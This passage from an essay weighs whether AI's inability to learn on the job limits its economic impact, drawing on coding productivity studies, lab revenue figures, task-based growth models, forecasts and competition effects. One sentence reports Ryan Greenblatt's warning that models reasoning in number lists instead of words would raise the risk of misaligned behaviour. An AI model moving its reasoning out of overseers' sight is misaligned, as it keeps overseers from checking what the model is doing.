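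Amodei's view falls between theirs and Patel's. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example is Claude Code, which is easy for a programmer to install and works the same way everywhere. Even so, he told Patel, individual enthusiasts and start-ups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food. The company has to get the tool through legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to understand why the tool is worth $50 million, explain this to people two levels below them, and plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. Old software that checks new code before release may also need rewriting.

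Both kinds of customer get the same model, so the gap of months between them is hard to attribute to the model. That gap is still short compared with the one or two years Amodei allows between the arrival of the much more capable AI he expects and trillions of dollars in revenue, which he says he could stretch to five. He has an obvious interest in explaining away slow sales, but he also plans Anthropic's spending around the lag. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that if Anthropic bought computing power for a trillion dollars of revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

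Mowshowitz thinks people will eventually build work around what frozen models do well, but that most companies are sensible not to have done it yet. A firm that spends a million dollars fitting a process to this spring's model may find that the autumn model would have worked without it. Rapid progress therefore gives firms a reason to wait. If progress stalled, the investment would soon be worth making. If he is right, today's figures are a poor guide to what today's models could eventually do, but nobody can check this while new models keep arriving.

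### More code, few more releases

The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where adoption has gone furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) changed as follows:

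| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards something a customer can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between the steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more code is a poor substitute for people checking it. If AI's output became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would raise the ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

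They also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. A growing share never reached even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither part of the study covers software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of agents' work.

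Either missing learning or slow adoption could make human review a bottleneck. Models may make mistakes that only someone who knows the project would catch, or companies may have kept a review procedure they designed when people wrote all the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company that changed its procedure. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

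The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. In the study's main estimate, AI raised pull requests by 46%, but two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero. The extra pull requests were larger than before and leaned towards new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting up their work.

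The company needed ten months, although it was keen and had an unlimited budget for tools. The announcement had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then rose further as that person used it more. That looks like adoption lag on a small scale, with developers learning to use a tool that couldn't adapt to them. But busy developers also use more AI, so some of the link may come from higher output leading to more AI use. Better models also came out during the study. AI users didn't clearly gain more than non-users after any of three releases, but after the last one only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

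Review became the bottleneck here too. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so it handed much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. So at least part of this bottleneck was a habit that a determined firm could change within a year. However, counting reversed changes is a crude test of quality, because a badly designed program can work for a long time before its flaws cause trouble.

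### Checking "4 orders of magnitude"

Patel also used AI companies' revenue to gauge how far their models fall short of knowledge workers. In December 2025, he wrote that if models were as capable as these workers, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He called revenue "4 orders of magnitude off", or too low by a factor of 10,000.

Anthropic's sales were then running at about $9 billion a year, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Such *run rates* are usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI at around $24 billion the following spring. Together, the two companies were therefore earning roughly $30 billion a year, perhaps a little less, when Patel wrote.

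Anthropic and OpenAI now earn much more. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October, by Sacra's estimate (*Anthropic*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

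The companies calculate revenue slightly differently, but that matters little in a comparison by powers of ten. The size of the gap depends far more on what revenue ought to be. Patel has mentioned $50 trillion for all human wages, "10s of trillions" for knowledge workers' wages, and "trillions" for what firms would spend on AI. Taking $20 trillion for the second and $2 trillion for the third gives:

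| Yardstick | How many times larger than revenue, December 2025 ($30 billion) | How many times larger, autumn 2026 ($130 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All wages, $50 trillion | 1,700 | 380 |
| Knowledge workers' wages, $20 trillion | 670 | 150 |
| Spending on AI, $2 trillion | 67 | 15 |

None of these gaps was ever a factor of 10,000. At $30 billion, that would have required a market of $300 trillion, more than twice world output. Only the gap between Anthropic alone and all the world's wages comes close to that factor. By Patel's own measure, what firms would spend, the gap was nearer two orders of magnitude and is now a little over one.

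Patel's forecast was also too cautious. He expected that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would "start earning 100s of billions in revenue". In 2026 two companies' combined revenue passed a rate of $100 billion a year, almost entirely from frozen models, so frozen models can reach the lowest rung of the ladder. Patel also wrote that models were getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold rise in revenue within a year.

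The remaining gap is also a poor measure of what AI still can't do, because AI is cheap. An agent that does an hour of a person's work for a tenth of the wage brings in a tenth of the revenue. If all of the two companies' $130 billion in revenue came from replacing human work at that price, it would correspond to $1.3 trillion of labour. The true figure is lower, because much of what customers buy doesn't replace anyone's work. Even full automation of $20 trillion of knowledge work would yield only $2 trillion in revenue at such prices, and competition could push that down further.

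Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023. Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the strong form of either explanation, that the economy needs 40 years to reorganize around AI or that it has no use for AI that can't retain what it learns on the job. The pace has become less even, though. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's run rate didn't change between the end of September and the end of November, according to EconoTimes, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

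### Firms and code with no history

If old procedures hold AI back, firms that have none should already show large effects. AI companies come closest to meeting that condition, because they are young, their staff know the tools better than anyone, and no sceptical board blocks adoption. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code, yet he guessed that coding models sped up the company's work overall by only 15 to 20%, compared with the 5% he would have guessed six months earlier.

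Slow adoption can hardly explain why the gain was so small there. But missing learning doesn't explain why the gain at least tripled in half a year, since the models still didn't learn on the job at the end of that time. The gain most likely grew because the models got better at ordinary programming. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast by October as they had before late 2025, which suggests that the improvement continued. At this firm, at least, the models' lack of skill seems to have limited the gain more than slow adoption or missing learning did.

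The app marketplaces offer a less direct test. Lone developers have no compliance department, and AI has evidently helped many of them finish apps, but those apps lacked users. Even if a start-up has no old procedures of its own, its customers do, and they still have to notice the product, trust it and give up whatever they used before.

He and colleagues made a sharper comparison within the company that wanted to double its output, measuring AI's effect separately in older and newer collections of code. The company's central program dates from 2012, and it has added hundreds of newer collections since. In collections started in 2022 or later, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones the rise was 12%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

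This is some of the best evidence for Patel's side. The company, its tools and its executives were the same in both cases, so a general reluctance to adopt AI can't explain the difference. Old code tends to contain odd choices whose reasons only a few long-serving people remember. A model that has only the code doesn't have those reasons and may undo the choices, as Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation once the explanation had dropped out of its summary. However, the newer code also uses more modern programming languages and tools, which models may be better at using, and the researchers couldn't separate this from the effect of the code's age. Developers may also be more careful with an old program that every customer depends on.

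### Jobs that need little local knowledge

AI's inability to learn after deployment should matter least in jobs where newcomers soon perform as well as anyone. If that inability is the main obstacle, AI's effects should already be large in those jobs and small in the rest. Programming seems to fit, because the code records much of what a new programmer needs to know. But programmers also adopt new tools early, and AI developers can train models on code more easily than on most work because a program can check the result. We would therefore expect AI to affect programming first under any of these explanations.

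The evidence from customer support is more useful. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that gave beginners what they lacked but added little to what veterans had learned.

Employment data show a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After controlling for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books more readily than knowledge gained from experience, which is very close to Patel's premise. But firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so young workers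 would also be affected first if AI could do everyone's job but was spreading slowly.

Two findings don't fit the pattern. He and colleagues found that senior developers at the software company gained 42% from AI and junior developers 27%. The difference was not statistically significant, but juniors should have gained more than seniors if models mainly made up for inexperience. Managers gained the most, at 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more of it.

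The other comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using AI chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the occupations, and the average effect was almost certainly below 1%. The 11 included customer support and IT support, which on Patel's account should have changed first, because local knowledge should be a smaller obstacle there than in law or accounting. The results show that adoption or general ability was the limit at the time, but the data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

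A better test would use Caplin and colleagues' survey to compare the Danish managers' estimates of learning times with recent changes in employment in each occupation. This could show whether AI has had its largest effects where people have least to learn. The comparison would have to allow for how easily a computer can check each kind of work.

### Why customers hold back

The most direct approach is to ask customers what they find lacking. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA project, drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. Its best-known claim is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its explanation was nearly the same as Patel's, that most of the systems didn't retain feedback, adapt to their setting or improve over time. People who were happy to use ChatGPT for a quick draft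 preferred a human colleague for complex or long-running work by about nine to one.

This is the clearest evidence from customers themselves that missing learning is holding the effects back, but it is weak. The sample was small, and the project develops technical foundations for agents that remember and learn, so the diagnosis supports its own work. Respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle to wider use. Most of the products they were judging lacked the memory files that have since become common.

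In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms that didn't use AI why they didn't, and the most common answer was that AI had no application in their business. A roofing company might well be right about this, but an accountancy firm that gave the same answer would more likely be unfamiliar with the tools.

Paying customers complain about things other than a lack of memory, as Amodei told Patel about the users of Claude Code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed several likely causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Users disliked some of its models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Anthropic's data retention terms caused problems with Fable, and some people thought the season was slow. He did not list lack of memory. The first two causes concern the quality of the models, and the data terms are an obstacle similar to the security reviews Amodei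 mentioned.

If customers did move from Claude to Astra for those reasons, they evidently lost little by switching models within a quarter, whereas an employer would think hard before replacing someone who had worked at the firm for two years with a somewhat cleverer newcomer. Either the customers' old models had built up little local knowledge, as Patel would expect, or the knowledge was in files that the next model could read, as when Mistral used Sonnet's rules for the banking tasks.

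Counting the customers who leave would miss most of the effect Patel describes. He kept paying for language models while also paying a person to tidy his transcripts, so he would appear in an AI company's records as a satisfied subscriber. A better measure would be the work that regular users try to hand over to AI and then take back, and why they take it back.

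## How much growth could each kind of AI produce?

When people take work back from AI, that also limits how much the economy gains from the work AI still does. Economists analyse this with a *task model* of production, in which output depends on many tasks, each done by a person or a machine.

The answer depends heavily on the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks (σ), or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, firms can't substitute at all, just as a car factory can't replace missing wheels with extra doors, so the scarcest task limits output. For example, the video editor who hands over nine of her ten tasks gets only ten times as much done, because she still has to do the tenth herself. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of just a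 few tasks would make total output unlimited. That can't be true of a whole economy, because even unlimited free software couldn't replace food.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour. Those estimates give an upper limit for σ and mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cite the falling share of American business income that goes to computers, which went from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

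### When some tasks become free

Suppose labour is the only input and workers, L in total, are spread evenly over all tasks. If y is the amount of each task that gets done, output is:

Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At the start y equals L for every task, so Y equals L too. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks, free and without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which now gets L/(1−s). Putting this into the formula gives:

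Y = [(1−s) × (L/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI does | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 1.78 times | 3–6% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7–15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 26–58% |

Jones and Tonetti treat about half of labour income as pay for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. On that basis, the first row roughly describes a frozen model that does half of all cognitive tasks and no physical ones. The second row describes an AI that has learned to do every cognitive task, including those that take months in a particular workplace, and the third row requires robots.

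Even the first row is far above the second rung of the ladder, which is one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year. Frozen models could therefore have a large effect without taking over a whole job. But the gains rise steeply as the last tasks are automated. At σ = 0, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. If the tasks that require learning on the job are automated last, automating them raises output by much more than their share of the working day suggests.

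A good deal of the gain comes from people changing jobs. At σ = 0 all of it does, because extra output from AI is useless until somebody does more of everything else. Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if nobody moves. The formula is then:

Y = L × (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Making all cognitive labour, a third of GDP, free and unlimited would raise GDP by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers then moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the same model would be nearly half, with the stock of machines unchanged. Office workers would need time to retrain as electricians, for example, so the gain in the first few years would probably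 be closer to the lower figure.

### Growth that continues

The gains in the table are one-off. An AI that could only ever do half of all tasks would at most quadruple output at σ = 0.5. That is enough for a little under eight years of growth at 20% a year, after which growth from this source would stop.

For growth to continue, the share of tasks that people do has to keep shrinking. If AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output multiplies each year by:

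(1−x)^(−1/(1−σ))

Growth of 20% a year, the bottom of the fifth rung, therefore requires AI to take over about 9% of the remaining tasks every year at σ = 0.5, and about 17% at σ = 0. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the American business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the human share fell by about 1.7% a year. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, and they call the measurement "heroic". On these figures, explosive growth needs automation at least five times as fast as it was between 1950 and 2023.

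They also calculated that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their existing tasks, the economy would have missed 87% of the growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. Making a model faster and cheaper at the same tasks would run into the same limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

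This alone doesn't show that AI must learn after deployment. A developer can release a new frozen model every few months, and each one can do tasks that the last one couldn't. The share of tasks left to humans would keep falling as long as this worked. Frozen models would fail to sustain fast growth only if some share of tasks stayed out of reach however often the developer retrained them. That limit would slow growth long before AI took over the last task it could do.

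### When AI costs money and makes mistakes

In practice AI isn't free, and people have to check its work. Suppose that doing a task with AI costs a fraction c of what the labour would have cost, and that checking takes a fraction v of the time a person would have needed to do the task. At σ = 0 the gain becomes:

1 / [(1−s) + s(c+v)]

If AI does 90% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of labour and its work needs no checking, output rises 5.3-fold, compared with tenfold if the AI were free. If the AI is free but every hour of work it replaces needs ten minutes of checking, output rises fourfold. With both the AI's cost and the checking, output rises about threefold, and halving the time spent on checking would then help about as much as automating the last tenth of the tasks.

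The cost of AI is probably the smaller problem. According to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the price of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. But reaching a higher level can still be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns to training in an experiment on sorting items into 500 classes. A 10% increase in training steps replaced about 5% more labour at small scale, but only about 1% more at medium scale. On tasks that demand great accuracy, full automation may therefore cost more than it saves, even when partial automation saves money.

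Cheaper computing does not by itself reduce the time people spend checking a model's work. A manager reads everything a new employee sends out at first, but very little of it after six months, because the employee has learned what the manager would have corrected. A model that keeps repeating its mistakes needs as much checking after six months as it did at the start. Learning on the job could therefore raise output, by reducing this checking, even on tasks that frozen models already do.

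Physical work is a harder limit to overcome. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The formula gives the same result for s = 50% and c = 1%, with no checking. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that the sectors hardest to improve take up a growing share of spending. The essay was written in the early years of language models, and much of what it says about their limits is out of date, but they still can't do physical construction work. An AI that learned office work perfectly would run into the same limit.

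### Published forecasts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will do and how soon.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, at the bottom of the range, is that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he combined evidence on which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, output would rise by about 0.75%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did a similar calculation with different data and got 0.7 points. When s is this small, bottlenecks hardly matter, so the result depends almost entirely on the list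 of tasks, and a list from 2024 is now mostly out of date.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives one of the highest growth estimates. It simulates an economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, until AI can do every task. The number of "digital workers" on each automated task depends on the computing power available to run them.

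*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho expected bottlenecks to slow growth, so they added investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can never change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about the fastest rate East Asian economies reached in the 20th century.

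GATE's results are hard to accept as forecasts, and Potlogea and Ho don't present them that way. The model's standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and they can't fully explain why investors disagree. The model leaves out the robots that manual work would need, the time technologies take to spread, and the supply of data.

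The last omission matters most for this question. In GATE, every task can be automated once someone has bought enough computing power, so frozen models can eventually do everything and claim B is false by assumption. The simulation can show how fast the economy might grow if local knowledge were no obstacle, but it can't show whether local knowledge is an obstacle.

Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth, partly because their σ is lower. GATE's standard setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Under the simple formula, free AI on 40% of tasks would multiply output by 3.7 at that value and by 2.1 at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines improve at rates seen in the past. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030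 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060.

Infinite output is a sign that the equations no longer describe an economy. Output stays finite if people must always do 3% of the tasks. Growth then accelerates for a while and later falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. For decades, growth looks almost the same with or without this limit, so we could not tell from strong growth in the 2030s whether AI would eventually be able to do the last few tasks.

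The two sides mostly accept the same algebra. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a version of the Jones and Tonetti model. He attributes the gap to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bottlenecks limit what any given share of automation can achieve, but they don't determine how quickly that share rises, which could be very quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

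For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. When asked to assume that AI soon surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, respondents forecast growth of 3.5% for 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

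One extra percentage point of growth a year for 20 years makes output 22% larger. In the simple formula, free AI could produce that increase by taking over 18% of tasks at σ = 0, or 10% at σ = 0.5. People who expect AI to outperform humans at many tasks, and still forecast 3.5% growth, must therefore believe that something will keep AI from doing most of those tasks. It could be regulation, cost, slow adoption, or work that needs someone with local knowledge.

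### Where learning would enter the calculation

None of these forecasts directly models learning on the job, but the simple formula shows what such learning could change. It would mainly affect s, because it could make tasks automatable that no amount of training in advance would cover. It could also reduce the time people spend on checking, but it could raise the cost of AI, especially if every customer needed a separate full set of weights. It wouldn't directly change σ, which depends on how tasks fit together, not on who does them.

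The closest thing to a model of such learning comes from Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, and more data makes machines better at it:

productivity of machines at a task = f × D^η

D is all the data the economy has accumulated on the task, and f measures how much a machine gets out of that data. The value of f is lower for work with many steps and rare feedback, such as running an election campaign. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. At η = 0.5, four times as much data makes machines twice as productive.

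People do a task better than machines until enough data about it accumulate. Workers produce those data by working, so labour in effect "trains its own replacement". If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks that people still do become valuable, so firms do more of them and data accumulate there too. Machines eventually take over almost all tasks. Wages rise at first and then stagnate.

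With a fixed stock of machines, though, the last tasks take a long time to automate, because the share of tasks done by people falls only as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t and took ten years to reach 10%, it would take a hundred to reach 1%. Machines could do the remaining tasks by then, but so badly that people would still be cheaper. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy in their model keep building machines, this slowdown no longer limits growth, which becomes explosive.

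Data about one task can also help automate another. If enough tasks are connected in this way, even through long chains, automation eventually spreads to all of them. In the meantime, automation can advance much faster in a well-connected core of tasks, which might include programming and mathematics, than in the rest of the economy, where there isn't yet enough useful data.

The model describes shared experience better than it describes Patel's editor, because in the model data never go out of date and every firm's data on a task are equally useful to everyone. But the biologist's way of preparing slides is useful only in her laboratory, and the producer may change her mind about openings next spring. The model also doesn't require an AI system's weights to change while it is in use. It would apply just as well to a developer that trained a new frozen system every month on records of real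 work.

### Copies that share what they learn

Patel expects a much more dramatic change once AI can learn on the job. In his June 2025 essay, he called it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one AI would take different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so in effect one AI would be learning every job in the world at once. Patel thinks this AI might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms.

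In December he passed on a suggestion from Beren Millidge about how this might work. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on the lessons in batches and send out better agents. Each agent would need only a general core of reasoning ability plus whatever its job required.

A million copies working around the clock would gain more than four million human working years of experience every year. But experience also depends on how long the world takes to respond. The copies could read a million contracts overnight, but they would have to wait months to see whether a new product succeeded, and they could learn only from the elections that were held. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt objected that the takeoff might not be so rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a great deal of computing power.

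Patel himself expects early versions of continual learning to fall well short of a person, so the explosion would start slowly. He also suggested that the diminishing returns from pooling might follow a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, going from one copy to a thousand would double the AI's ability, and going from a thousand to a million would double it again.

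A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that many jobs involve such a wide range of rare situations that even the billionth copy of a researcher would see something important that all the others had missed. The reader also pointed out that helping a person is very different from fully replacing one.

The lessons an AI learns after deployment can become more valuable as they become rarer. A rare situation has little effect on an AI's average performance, but it may be the reason a firm still keeps a person on the job. If people do only 2% of the work and AI takes over half of that, output doubles when tasks can't substitute for one another (σ = 0), because human work is the bottleneck.

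Suppose the human share of tasks falls with the 0.1 power of the number of copies. Each doubling then cuts the human share by about 7%, and raises output by 7% at σ = 0 or 15% at σ = 0.5. The economy could keep growing at those rates if the number of copies doubled every year, or at 26% or 58% a year if the number grew tenfold every year. So diminishing returns don't rule out explosive growth, but they make it depend on how fast companies can build chips, power stations and eventually robots, and it would slow when construction slowed.

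### Would the leader run away with it?

Patel's forecasts about competition have changed more than his forecasts about learning. In December 2025 he did not expect runaway gains for the first company to solve continual learning, because he thought other laboratories would see from the product how it worked, copy it and improve on it. He observed that earlier advantages that should have compounded, such as having the most users, had done little to weaken competition, and that the three leading companies changed rank every month or even faster. He guessed that staff moves, rumours or reverse engineering were spreading the methods.

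In August 2026, Patel predicted that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once use becomes part of training. The best model would attract the most difficult and useful work, and learn the most from it. Laboratories would also have to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned from use, such a delay would mean four months of lost experience.

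He also predicted that customers would become locked in. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. If the model had spent months learning how a company worked, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier could charge much more. Companies would anticipate this and try to avoid it. Patel expects AI labs to respond by offering discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions, and perhaps by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

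These predictions are partly compatible, because a rival could work out within months how to build a learning system and still lack the millions of working sessions that the leader's system had learned from. Patel's earlier point was about the first company to find the method, while his later one is about the company with the most customers.

Lock-in can also occur when learning has diminishing returns. A client has a reason to stay with a supplier whose model has learned its habits, even if that knowledge is worthless to anyone else. But this protects every supplier, so the leader can't easily win customers from the laboratories behind it or gain experience from serving them. Suppliers would compete fiercely for new customers, and the resulting market shares would then stay fixed. Lock-in would be weaker if the lessons were stored in files that another company's model could read.

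The accelerating lead is much harder to reconcile with what Patel wrote in December. If a model's quality rises with the 0.1 power of its experience, a laboratory with ten times as much experience as its rival has a model that is only 26% better. At an exponent of 0.5, the model would be more than three times as good, and the rival probably couldn't compete. The length of the lead also depends on how fast use is growing. A rival with a tenth of the leader's experience would reach the leader's current level in a year if everybody's experience grows tenfold annually, but would need more than three years if it doubles annually. The leader's position would therefore become safer as the market matured and growth slowed, which gives laboratories a reason to compete for customers now.

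Nobody has measured the exponent for learning from deployment. It probably varies between jobs, and is low for routine consulting and higher for research. One company could therefore come to dominate some kinds of work while competition stayed close in others.

Competition affects growth as well as profits. A supplier whose customers can't leave may charge nearly as much as the labour it replaces, so firms will automate less than they would if it charged only its costs. A firm that refuses to share its sessions protects itself, but the pooled model learns less. Farboodi and colleagues find that markets generally do a poor job of directing data accumulation, because firms ignore what their data are worth to everyone else. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a planner trying to get the most from the economy would first put more machines to work on the tasks with the least data,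 since those are the future bottlenecks. Patel's discounts for customers who share hard and economically important work would push in roughly that direction, though the laboratory that paid for the data would have little reason to share what it learned with its rivals.

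## Could frozen models invent the learning they lack?

No laboratory can gain a lead from models that learn in deployment until someone works out how to make a model learn on the job. Frozen models already write most of Anthropic's code, so they will probably help with that research. If they can also supply the ideas, general AI and large economic effects might be delayed only briefly, even if both require learning after deployment.

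### Research first, learning second

Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He expected superhuman programming in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's date for AI that can do a small firm's taxes. Their only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job. Patel gave even odds that it would happen by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028.

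Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers to speed up the discovery of better algorithms. AI would then take over the rest of AI research, speeding it up again. As a result, a method that intuitively seems due in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028. Fitting four years of ordinary progress into the rest of that year would require algorithms to improve at four to five times their usual pace.

Ryan Greenblatt predicted the same order of events. He thought models could automate AI research without learning as efficiently as the best humans, because developers can make up for inefficiency with more practice, data and computation. He also thought better continual learning might grow out of in-context learning. Models might, for instance, reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, though he warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned behaviour. If continual learning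 did grow out of in-context learning, models could gain the missing ability without anyone working out how to update weights safely.

Forecasts of when AI will automate research differ by years. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a simple February model by Thomas Kwa that puts 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Benjamin Todd had extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

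### How long does a new paradigm take?

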